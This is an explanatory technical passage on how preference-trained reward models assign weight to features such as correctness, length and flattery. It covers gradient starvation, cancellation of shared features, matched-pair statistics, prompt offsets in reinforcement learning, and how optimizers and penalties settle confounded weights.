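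In the paper's simplest experiment, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points on a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In another, the points were in slightly different positions, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a small margin. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was close to zero, but its boundary ran very near some of the points. Training for longer didn't help, and neither did dropout, batch normalization, weight decay, the Adam optimizer or a different architecture.

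The small shift had the same effect as going from disagreeing to unanimous raters in the linear examples, except that here the leftover errors were useful. Before the shift, the horizontal coordinate alone couldn't classify every point, so the network learned from its errors to use the vertical one too. After the shift, the horizontal coordinate was enough, and the network didn't use the vertical one, even though doing so would have made the classifier more robust.

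To define starvation mathematically, *Gradient Starvation* treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters, the approximation that Zhao describes. A feature is then a direction in which the network's outputs can change together across the training examples, and its strength s measures how much they change. Let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

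dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0,

so that making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when their learning is slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain some of both.

Gradient starvation is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. Its definition compares stronger features with weaker ones, regardless of which came first in training. The proof also includes weight decay, so the linear approximation has a single best solution that doesn't depend on the order of training. A network could therefore starve a feature without showing the order effect that Kamin found in rats.

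Starvation is useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from fitting noise. It becomes harmful when the dominant feature stops being reliable, as length does once a chatbot has learned to pad its answers.

The remedy in *Gradient Starvation* is spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For a reward model, the natural output to penalize is the score gap z, so the loss for each pair would become

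−log σ(z) + (λ/2) z².

In the crescent experiment, this penalty led the network to a curved boundary with a wide margin. With the penalty, the loss no longer keeps falling as the gap grows. At λ = 0.1, the loss for every pair is lowest at a gap of 1.63, so training on a pair with a larger gap pushes the weights down.

Suppose the correct answer is 300 words longer in half the pairs and 100 words longer in the rest. Under the plain logistic loss, the weights on correctness and length approach equal values, so pairs with a larger difference in length get a larger reward gap. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when every pair has the same gap. This is possible only if length has a weight of 0, and correctness then gets a weight of 1.63.

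That is the result a developer would want, but it depends on length being the feature whose difference varies. If the length difference were constant and correctness came in degrees, the penalty would favour length. The penalty also fails to undo blocking when both features always differ by 1. If correctness starts at 4 and length at 0, their sum falls to 1.63 while their difference stays at 4, so correctness ends at 2.82 and length at −1.18. The penalty also brings overexpectation back, because it makes the best gap finite.

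*Gradient Starvation* studied classifiers and Dawson studied single artificial neurons, so neither is direct evidence about blocking in a reward model. A direct test would copy the conditioning experiments. One model would first train on pairs that differ only in feature A, and a control model would train on the same number of pairs that differ in an unrelated feature, as Maes and colleagues did with their animals. Both would then train on pairs that differ in A and B together. The calculations predict that, with unanimous labels and no weight decay, the preference for B alone should slowly recover as the second stage gets longer, while a pair that sets A against B should continue to show the full effect of the first stage.

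## Features that both answers share

Features compete for weight only when the two answers differ in them. Both answers respond to the same prompt, and often the same chatbot wrote both, so they tend to share a language, a tone and a layout. Subtracting one score from the other removes the contribution of these shared features, so the comparison provides no evidence about their weights. Sometimes a developer wants this, but it can also leave an arbitrary weight on a feature that will matter later.

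### Why shared features cancel

Suppose feature i has the same value k in both answers. Its contribution to the score gap is

w_i k − w_i k = 0,

whatever the weight. Its feature difference Δφ_i is also zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to its weight is

∂L/∂w_i = −(p − σ(w·Δφ)) Δφ_i = 0.

When both answers in a pair have the same value for feature i, training on that pair doesn't change the feature's weight, w_i, whatever the label or the size of the error. Even a pair that the model ranks badly wrong changes only the weights on features that differ. If the two answers have the same value for feature i in every training pair, the loss is the same for all values of w_i, so the data can't identify w_i, and more pairs of the same kind don't help.

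The consequences depend on why the feature is equal. Write the reward as

r(x, y) = b + a(x) + g(x, y),

where b is a constant, a(x) depends only on the prompt x, and g(x, y) also depends on the answer y. The constant is the bias term that many score heads add to the weighted sum. The prompt term might, for example, lower the score of every answer to a legal question by two points. Both terms cancel whenever the two answers respond to the same prompt, including in comparisons that nobody has made yet. A property of the answer, such as a closing offer of further help, is part of g. It cancels only in pairs where both answers happen to have it.

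In a conditioning experiment, the context competes with the tone for the shared error. In a reward model, a feature that both answers share cancels out of the score gap whatever its weight, so it can't absorb any of the error or block another feature. If a developer added a constant input directly to the feature differences, its weight would measure how much raters favour whichever answer appears first.

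### One hundred pairs

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and in 16 of them one answer flatters the user and the other doesn't. Raters chose the flattering answer in 12 of the 16 and the plain one in 4. In the remaining 84 pairs, both answers flatter or neither does. If flattery is the only feature, the total loss is

L(w) = −12 log σ(w) − 4 log σ(−w) + 84 log 2.

Its slope is 16σ(w) − 12, which is zero when σ(w) = 12/16. The fitted weight is therefore

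w = log(12/4) = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

The 84 other pairs add 58.2 to the loss and nothing to its slope. With 84,000 of them, the weight would still be 1.10.

The estimate comes from only 16 pairs, split 12 to 4, so its standard error is √(1/12 + 1/4), or about 0.58. If raters didn't care about flattery, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. A developer can gauge how much evidence a dataset holds about a feature by counting the pairs that differ in it.

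With more than one feature, the 84 pairs can still affect the weight on flattery indirectly. Suppose the flattering answer was also the correct one in all 16 pairs, and the other 84 pairs differ only in correctness, with the correct answer winning 63 of them. Those 84 pairs set the weight on correctness to log(63/21), which is again 1.10. Correctness then fully explains the 12 wins out of 16, and the weight on flattery is zero. The 84 pairs never update the flattery weight directly, but they change the error used to update it in the other 16.

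### Matched pairs in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use the same loss in conditional logistic regression, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a chapter by Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, shows that for matched pairs the method amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences within each pair, with no constant term and every pair counted as a success. The person with the disease corresponds to the chosen answer, the person without it to the rejected answer, and whatever they are matched on to the prompt.

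IARC's *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data* uses data from a study of 63 women with endometrial cancer in a retirement community near Los Angeles. The researchers matched each patient with women from the same community who were born within a year of her, had the same marital status and had moved in at about the same time. With one healthy woman per patient, there were 29 pairs in which only the patient had taken oestrogen and 3 in which only the healthy woman had. The estimated odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.67, and its logarithm, 2.27, is the fitted weight. The other 31 pairs had no effect on the weight.

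The obvious alternatives to discarding half the pairs give wrong answers. One is to predict separately whether each answer was chosen and fit an offset for every prompt. IARC shows that for matched pairs this squares the odds ratio. In the flattery example, exactly one answer in each pair wins, so the two predicted probabilities must add up to 1. In the 16 pairs that differ, this makes the offset −w/2 and gives the flattering answer a probability of σ(w/2). Setting that equal to 12/16 gives a weight of 2.20, twice the correct value.

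The other alternative is to ignore the pairing and compare all the chosen answers with all the rejected ones. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting such research, warns that this usually biases the odds ratio toward 1. Suppose both answers flatter in 42 of the 84 shared pairs and neither does in the other 42. Then 54 of the chosen answers and 46 of the rejected ones flatter, which gives a weight of 0.32. Subtraction avoids both errors because it removes the offsets without estimating them.

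A matched study can't measure the effect of anything used for matching. The Los Angeles data can't show whether older women have a higher risk of this cancer, since both women in a pair are the same age. Epidemiologists accept this limitation because they choose what to match on. But a developer who samples both answers from one chatbot matches them on every habit that the chatbot never varies, usually without meaning to.

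### Prompt-only offsets and the trained chatbot

A missing prompt offset does no harm if developers use the reward model only to compare answers to the same prompt, such as when picking the best of several. Reinforcement learning is a less obvious case because it uses the scores' numerical values, not just their order.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the chatbot seen as a set of probabilities π(y|x) for each answer to each prompt. The usual goal is a high average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which is the chatbot before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

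π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. Adding a(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(a(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, so the factors cancel and the optimal policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

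Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, advise against comparing scores between prompts, because adding a suitable offset to all of one prompt's scores can reverse any such comparison without changing the loss. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, adding 5 to the score of every answer to the second prompt puts the second answer ahead. A developer who discards all answers with negative scores is partly filtering by these arbitrary offsets.

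Offsets may leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they can still affect how training reaches it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts from each reward a learned estimate of the average reward for that prompt, and uses the difference to decide which answers to make more likely. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and the estimate starts at 0.5. The differences are +0.5 and −0.5. Adding an offset of 5 to both rewards makes them 5.5 and 4.5, so PPO at first raises the probability of whichever answer it samples, including the worse one. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO's updates change with the offset if the initial estimate stays the same. The offset cancels in reward-model training, which subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, but PPO has to learn it by correcting errors in its estimate, much as the weight of the context in a conditioning box comes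 to reflect the base rate of food.

Some newer algorithms avoid this problem. According to Lambert, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO normalizes rewards within such a group. The offset cancels in both cases. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, uses the difference between two answers' rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers beat PPO's 57% of the time. But P3O also updates on whole answers, whereas PPO works token by token, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from removing the offset.

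Offsets can also mislead anyone measuring a reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues point out that adding a prompt offset changes the weights in a linear fit to the reward, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a hard question two points less, and hard questions also get longer answers. A regression across all prompts would then show a penalty on length, even if length has no effect on how the model scores different answers to the same question. Fitting the weights to differences within each prompt would avoid this mistake.

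### Answer properties that no training pair varied

The invariance proof assumes that the extra reward is the same for every possible answer to a prompt. A property that all the training answers share meets this condition only within the training data. Once the chatbot can produce answers with and without the property, the property's weight in the reward model affects which answers reinforcement learning favours.

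For example, suppose none of the training answers cites a source. The weight on citations, w, then keeps its starting value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. Suppose also that the chatbot cites a source in one answer in a thousand before reinforcement learning, that β is 0.1, and that answers with and without citations otherwise earn the same reward. The odds of a citation under the optimal policy are exp(w/β) times the original odds, which gives the following rates.

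| Weight on citations | Answers with a citation after optimization |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.005% |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 29% |

All four reward models have exactly the same training loss, and nothing in the data favours one row over another. The weight would be harmless only if the chatbot could never cite a source, since the formula can't raise a probability of zero.

In a real reward model, no single entry of the hidden state stands for citations, so their effective weight can change even when the two answers in every training pair match on them. If adding a citation shifts the hidden state h by a vector u, the reward changes by w·u. Each training step moves w by a multiple of the difference between the two answers' hidden states, which changes w·u whenever that difference has a component along u. If raters prefer formal answers, one unit of formality might come to earn 2 points.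 If a citation shifts h in the same way as 0.3 units of formality, it then earns 0.6 points, as in the last row of the table.

This kind of spillover also lets reward models score new answers sensibly. Raters who like formal answers may well like citations too, but they may like only accurate citations, and the training pairs contain no evidence either way. A benchmark built from similar answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues stress that developers test reward models on a fixed collection of answers, while the optimized chatbot produces a different mix. To learn a property's weight, developers need pairs in which only one answer has that property.

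### How the prompt still affects the comparison

A prompt's own score cancels, but the prompt can still change the weights of an answer's features. In the cancer data, for example, the fitted weight for a history of gall-bladder disease differs by age. For patients under 70, there were 7 pairs in which only the patient had this history and 1 in which only the healthy woman did, which gives a weight of 1.95. At 70 and over, the counts were 6 and 4, which gives 0.41. So a matched study can estimate how age changes the effect of another factor, even though it can't estimate the effect of age itself. With only 18 informative pairs, this difference in weights could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

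Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that prompts rarely act as a simple offset. In their example, both summaries and creative writing can be too short or too long, but the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal story. Let z be an answer's conciseness and γ the ideal level for the task. With numbers chosen for illustration, let the reward be

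r = −0.1(z − γ)²,

with γ = 8 for summaries and γ = 3 for stories. Compare an answer with z = 7 and one with z = 4. For a summary, the concise answer leads by 1.5 points and wins with probability 0.82. For a story, it trails by 1.5 points and wins with probability 0.18. The general score gap is

r₁ − r₂ = −0.1(z₁² − z₂²) + 0.2γ(z₁ − z₂).

The γ² terms cancel because they depend only on the prompt. But γ also multiplies the difference in conciseness, and that product remains after the subtraction. A linear score head can't multiply task by conciseness, so the backbone has to supply the product as a feature.

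A reward model can lower its loss without learning such products. Each prompt in a typical dataset comes with its own pair of answers, so a model that scored the answers alone could still rank many pairs correctly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that scored well on benchmarks, by replacing the prompts in pairs from its training data with others chosen at random. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed close to their original values.

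This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if both answers are irrelevant to the new prompt, it's unclear how large the gap should be. A well-written answer might still deserve to beat a badly written one. The test does show that much of the gap came from the answers themselves.

Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on how the answer fits the prompt. The prompt-free part can produce the whole score gap between two answers, unlike the prompt-only offset a(x), which cancels in every comparison. To find the prompt-free gap, they search for the number that makes the predicted preference average one half when subtracted from the model's gaps under various prompts. If the gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under an equally likely alternative, the prompt-free gap is 2. The prompt-related gap is then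 +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second.

The method weights each prompt by how likely it is given the two answers. This makes the split hard to interpret when the answers are very specific. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced them, the method assigns the whole gap to the prompt-free part, even if the model's scores depend heavily on the prompt. Mao and colleagues also warn that the additive form may not suit every model or dataset, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a reward.

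The method uses the split to choose training pairs. At each step, the model trains on pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for later. On a dataset in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs, ordinary training quickly produced a large prompt-free preference for length. The method raised the average score on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, from 50.6% to 55.8%. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model, which had about a billion parameters, performed poorly with either method.

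In another of their datasets, the correct label depended on the prompt. They took half of the original pairs and added a copy of each, with an instruction at the end of the prompt to make the answer as short or as long as possible. The instruction always favoured the answer that raters had originally rejected, so the copy reversed the label. A model that ignored the prompt would receive contradictory labels for the same two answers. Ordinary training scored 46.4% on RewardBench and the new method 51.6%. Training on the original pairs alone scored 52.0%, so the new method prevented most of the drop in score but gained nothing from the additional pairs.

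The results on ordinary data were stronger. With 300,000 pairs from a public collection, the RewardBench average rose from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral-7B. A rival method that also changes the training data reached 77% and 70%. These gains show that the choice of pairs matters, but they don't prove that greater attention to the prompt caused the improvement.

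### Shared features in the backbone

The cancellation proof treats features as fixed. When developers also train the backbone, a feature with equal values in both answers can still cause learning. Suppose the backbone computes politeness as

h = u₁ × (number of times "please" appears) + u₂ × (number of times "thank you" appears),

and both u₁ and u₂ start at 1. The chosen answer has one "please" and the rejected answer has one "thank you", so both have a politeness of 1 and the score head's weight on politeness gets no gradient. But raising u₁ would raise only the chosen answer's score, and raising u₂ would raise only the rejected answer's. If politeness is the only feature, with a head weight of 0.5, the error is 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves u₁ to 1.025 and u₂ to 0.975. The two answers now differ in politeness, and on the next step the score head starts to learn as well.

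The backbone's gradient is proportional to the head's weight, so even an arbitrary starting weight on a shared feature can affect what the backbone learns. If both answers had used the same polite phrase, the backbone gradients would have cancelled too. A constant offset in the reward always cancels, whichever parts of the model the developers train.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, study pairs in which the answers share almost everything. At the score head, the size of the gradient is exactly

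|1 − σ(d)| × ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where d is the chosen answer's lead and h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers. The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the hidden states. For the backbone, they derive only an upper limit proportional to the same two factors. This limit assumes that answers with similar hidden states also respond similarly to changes in the backbone, which isn't true in the politeness example.

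The measurements suggest that the pattern still generally holds. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the total gradient grew with the distance. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. A typical reasoning pair contains correct code and a nearly identical version with one logical error, whereas a safety pair might contain a refusal and a full answer to a harmful request. The logical error matters most to a human reader but produces only a small difference in the hidden state.

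Xie and colleagues call this a bias in the loss, and it's also how salience works in the delta rule. Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the running average distance to that pair's distance. If the running average is 5.5 and two pairs each have an error of 0.5 but distances of 10 and 1, ordinary training gives the score head gradients of 5 and 0.5. With NormBT, both gradients are 2.75.

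Under NormBT, the score gap still changes faster for the pair with the larger distance. Each step changes the gap by the size of the weight change times the distance, so the ratio of the two pairs' changes falls only from 100 to 10. Dividing by the squared distance instead would make the changes equal. This difference did not arise in Adaline, because all its inputs were +1 or −1, so every pattern had the same length. NormBT also changes which weights fit best when raters disagree, as unequal learning rates did in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

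Xie and colleagues trained two open models on two sets of 80,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the change in the mean of all four categories.

| Base model | Training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | +2.3 points |
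| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | +1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | +1.2 points |

Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was greatest at small distances, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell in some other cases, for example by 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 points on safety for the Llama model trained on Skywork data.

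Other results make the explanation less certain. Capping the gradient raised the first model's reasoning score to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's improvement, even though a cap doesn't strengthen the weak updates. A stricter cap lowered the score to 73.2%. Without the running average, NormBT's reasoning score dropped to 65.0%, well below ordinary training's score, so the method depends on keeping the scale of the updates steady.

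NormBT also did better when the reward model picked the best of up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, judged the picks. The smaller model's training pairs came from the same collection, so the two models could share biases that the test would miss.

Rescaling the loss helps only if the answers differ at least slightly in the relevant property. If a property affects both hidden states identically, its difference is zero, so its gradient stays zero no matter what factor multiplies the loss.

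## Features that always differ together

The data can't always separate two features, even if both differ in every pair. If the correct answer is always exactly 200 words longer than the wrong one, every comparison tests correctness and length together, just as every trial with the light and the tone tested both cues. The raters' choices then determine how much the two features are worth in total, but not how the model divides that total between them.

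### What the comparisons identify

Data identify a set of weights if no other set makes the same predictions. Take two sets, w and w′. They give a pair the same probability when σ(w·Δφ) = σ(w′·Δφ), and because σ always increases, this requires

(w − w′)·Δφ = 0.

If this holds in every training pair, no label can favour one set over the other.

Suppose that feature 1 always differs by c times as much as feature 2, so that Δφ₁ = cΔφ₂ in every pair. The score gap is then

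w₁Δφ₁ + w₂Δφ₂ = (c w₁ + w₂) Δφ₂.

Two features are perfectly confounded when the difference in the first is always c times the difference in the second. The likelihood then depends on their weights only through c w₁ + w₂. In the opening example, let a be the weight on correctness and b the weight on each hundred words. The correct answer's reward is higher by a + 2b. As with the light and the tone, raising a by 2 while lowering b by 1 leaves this difference, and so the likelihood, unchanged.

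In general, a direction v is unidentified if v·Δφ = 0 in every pair. A single matrix contains all such directions, because

vᵀ E[ΔφΔφᵀ] v = E[(v·Δφ)²].

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. The unidentified directions are therefore the null space of E[ΔφΔφᵀ], the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. The simplest case is a feature that both answers always share. The null space can also involve three or more features, even if no two of them are proportional. For example, if the length difference always equals the correctness difference plus the politeness difference, then raising the weights on correctness and politeness by 1 and lowering the weight on length by 1 doesn't change the model's predictions.

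Chess ratings have the same problem when two leagues never play each other. Adding 100 points to every player's rating in one league doesn't change the predictions for games within either league. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that reward model scores are likewise comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

Each pair can add at most one identified direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so 4,000 pairs can't identify every weight in a linear head on that model. Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough, since a pair with the same feature differences as an earlier one adds no new direction.

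### More pairs and other losses

Add any multiple k of an unidentified direction v to the weights. The score gap in pair i becomes

(w + kv)·Δφ_i = w·Δφ_i + k(v·Δφ_i) = w·Δφ_i.

Any loss that depends on the weights only through these gaps keeps the same value. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, squared error, the finite margin in IPO and the rescaled loss in NormBT, with any labels and any number of pairs. A million more comparisons in which the correct answer is 200 words longer would give a very precise estimate of a + 2b but would not determine a and b separately.

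A Bayesian calculation gives the same result. Suppose that a and b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the data determine a + 2b exactly. The standard deviation of a falls only from 1 to 0.89, and more data of this kind cannot reduce it further.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for a method that infers how much a user cares about various measures of quality. Once the directions that the comparisons span are fixed, the posterior in the remaining directions equals the prior. One of the paper's tasks has 29 measures whose weights must add up to 1, which leaves 28 directions, and ten comparisons can span at most ten of them. In simulations with users drawn from the method's own prior, its 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons, averaged over three tasks.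 A correct prior can work well in the directions that the comparisons don't span, but the comparisons can't show whether the prior is correct there.

Theorems about reward learning that promise convergence are consistent with all this. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n), for d features and n pairs. They measure the error as

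√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)),

where Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the training pairs. This is the typical error in the score gaps of those pairs. If the true weights are 2.20 on correctness and 0 on length, a model with weights of 0.44 and 0.88 has an error of zero by this measure.

Low error on the training pairs doesn't guarantee good choices elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons the model learns from.

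### Perfect and strong correlation

A property like word count rarely differs in exact proportion to correctness. More often, the correct answer is longer in most pairs and shorter in a few. Those few pairs make it possible to separate the effects of length and correctness, given a large enough sample.

Suppose the correct answer is 200 words longer in most pairs and 200 words shorter in the rest, and raters choose it 90% of the time in both groups. The data now determine two gaps, a + 2b and a − 2b, and a is half their sum. The variance of a gap estimated from m pairs is about 1/(0.09m), because the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1. The table shows how many pairs it takes to estimate a with a standard error of 0.2. The correlations assume that the two answers appear in random order.

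| Pairs where the correct answer is shorter | Correlation of the two differences | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 280 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 770 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 7,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 70,000 |
| None | 1 | No number is enough |

The last three rows look similar if you check only the correlation. When the unusual pairs are rare, the estimate requires about 70 of them, regardless of dataset size.

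Even with enough unusual pairs in the data, training may stop before the model has learned much from them. For example, 8,000 pairs of which 80 are unusual are enough to estimate a with a standard error of 0.19. But after one pass of plain gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of 0.01, the model gives the short correct answer about a 51% chance of being preferred to the long wrong one, although raters prefer it 90% of the time. The typical pairs determine a + 2b almost at once, while the unusual pairs change how that sum is split between a and b about a hundred times more slowly. A developer couldn't tell from the finished model's wrong preference alone whether the data lacked the evidence or training had stopped too soon.

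Some ambiguity remains even when the data identify every weight. Xing models a rater's log-odds as a default leaning plus the product of the rater's attention and the true difference in quality. If raters lean toward long answers by habit, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. The weight on length will then describe their choices accurately, but it won't show whether they would still want the longer answer after careful thought. When attention is unknown, a label gives information only about the product of attention and the quality difference. Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, and with no attention it is impossible to tell.

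To separate confounded features, developers need pairs in which the features differ in new combinations. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference is least well covered by the existing data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for controlling such factors deliberately instead of gathering data passively.

### Starting weights and feature scale

When the comparisons can't decide the split, the training procedure does. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of Δφ to the weights. Along an unidentified direction v, the change is

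v·Δw = η (p − σ(w·Δφ)) (v·Δφ) = 0,

so the starting value of v·w stays exactly where it was. In the running example, each update changes b by twice as much as a, and 2a − b never changes.

Suppose both weights start at zero and the correct answer is always 200 words longer and wins 90% of comparisons. To predict that rate, the model needs a score gap of 2.20. The weights grow in proportion to the feature differences, 1 for correctness and 2 for length, and end at 0.44 and 0.88. Length then contributes 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 points, or 80% of the gap, the same share that the tone had when it overshadowed the light. If the correct answer is instead 200 words shorter, its score relative to the wrong answer is 0.44 − 1.76 = −1.32, and the model gives it a 21% chance of winning.

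The split depends on the units. If the developer records length in thousands of words instead of hundreds, the length difference is 0.2 and length supplies only 4% of the gap. Units affected only the speed of learning in the identified case, but here they also determine whether the short correct answer gets the higher reward. In a real reward model nobody chooses the units, because the backbone determines how much the hidden state differs between correct and incorrect answers and between long and short ones.

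A good starting point can also wear off. Suppose that a starts at 2 and b at 0, so the model initially prefers the short correct answer by two points, and that raters are unanimous. The gap on the training pairs, s = a + 2b, then keeps growing, while 2a − b stays at 4. The short correct answer's lead over the long wrong one is

a − 2b = (4 × 4 − 3s)/5,

which turns negative once s passes 5.33. This happens when the learning rate times the number of updates reaches about 41, roughly halfway through the single pass described above. The model ranks every training pair correctly the whole time.

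The weights of a new score head usually start at small random values. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads independently on the same data and the same two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 in each of four benchmark categories. Constant offsets between the heads couldn't explain all the disagreement. Because the heads shared a backbone and data, the disagreement must have come from randomness in training, such as the starting weights, though some of it may involve weights that the data identify only weakly.

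### Penalties and optimizers

Developers can add a penalty to select one solution from those that fit equally well. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, gradually removes the effect of the starting weights and leads to the solution where that sum is smallest. This solution puts 0.44 on correctness and 0.88 on length, the same weights that plain gradient descent reaches from zero. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead. One unit of weight on length adds two points to the score gap, while one unit on correctness adds only one, so the L1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on length.

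The gradient for length is always twice the gradient for correctness. Adam rescales each weight's gradient using its past gradients, which cancels this factor of 2, so both weights move by the same amount. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore moves the weights along the unidentified direction, but this movement comes from the rescaling, not from information provided by raters.

The values in the table hold if the win rate is 90% and the penalties are too weak to change the gap noticeably. The last column gives the predicted chance that the correct answer wins when it is 200 words shorter.

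| Training procedure | a | b | Length's share of the gap | Short correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent from zero | 0.44 | 0.88 | 80% | 21% |
| Plain descent, a starts at 2 | 2.04 | 0.08 | 7% | 87% |
| Plain descent, length in thousands of words | 2.11 | 0.04 | 4% | 88% |
| Weight decay | 0.44 | 0.88 | 80% | 21% |
| L1 penalty | 0 | 1.10 | 100% | 10% |
| Adam-like steps from zero | 0.73 | 0.73 | 67% | 32% |

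For comparison, b is per hundred words in every row. All six models have a training loss of 0.325.

Gunasekar and colleagues study almost the same example, a single input of (1, 2) with a target of 1. Every loss with one finite best prediction has the same line of perfect solutions, and the optimizer determines which point on it training reaches. From starting weights of (1, 1), plain gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2). An algorithm that multiplies weights instead of adding to them ends at (0.5, 0.25), and they show that changing its momentum setting can move the endpoint again, even though nobody chooses momentum to express how much correctness matters.

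The structure of the network has a similar effect. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews results for linear networks whose layers are diagonal matrices. These networks make linear predictions, as a score head does, but with enough training on the logistic loss they reach sparse weights, much as they would with an L1 penalty. If the starting weights are large relative to the accuracy at which training stops, the network instead favours the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰. Training that stops at any realistic loss can therefore produce different weights from the maximum-margin limit described in the earlier section on the logistic loss.

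*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent in two-layer networks trained to separate clusters of artificial data. Gradient descent found a straight boundary, whereas Adam used more varied features and found a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. The linear example is loosely consistent with this, since Adam lowers length's share from 80% to 67%, but the short correct answer still loses. Real hidden states also have no single coordinate for correctness or length, so Adam's equal steps apply to coordinates that mix the two.

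A penalty added for another purpose can also break the tie. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the square of the two answers' summed reward so that scores from several reward models can be combined, which is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary offset for every prompt. In the running example, the summed reward includes the answers' summed length, which varies from prompt to prompt, whereas exactly one answer is correct in every pair. If the head has a bias term, the penalty is therefore lowest when length has no weight. If answers varied in correctness from prompt to prompt and their summed length stayed constant, the same penalty would favour length.

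### Simplicity and pretrained knowledge as tie-breakers

Two things influence the split between the features before any reward training begins. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and the pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about correctness. Whether these influences help depends on whether the intended feature is the simpler or more familiar one.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings that mixed the cues. Three kinds of network chose colour almost every time, and the preference barely changed over ten random starts. Two of the three scored at chance on the other cues. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity ahead of gender and age. Scimeca and colleagues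 argue that networks prefer cues with shorter descriptions because many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one.

This bias is consistent, but it works against a developer who wants the model to learn shape. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a reward learning example in which a person wants a robot to pick up the large box, and the large box is always the same colour. A reward model can fit every comparison using colour alone. Length is probably also a simpler feature than correctness, because counting words takes much less computation than checking a proof.

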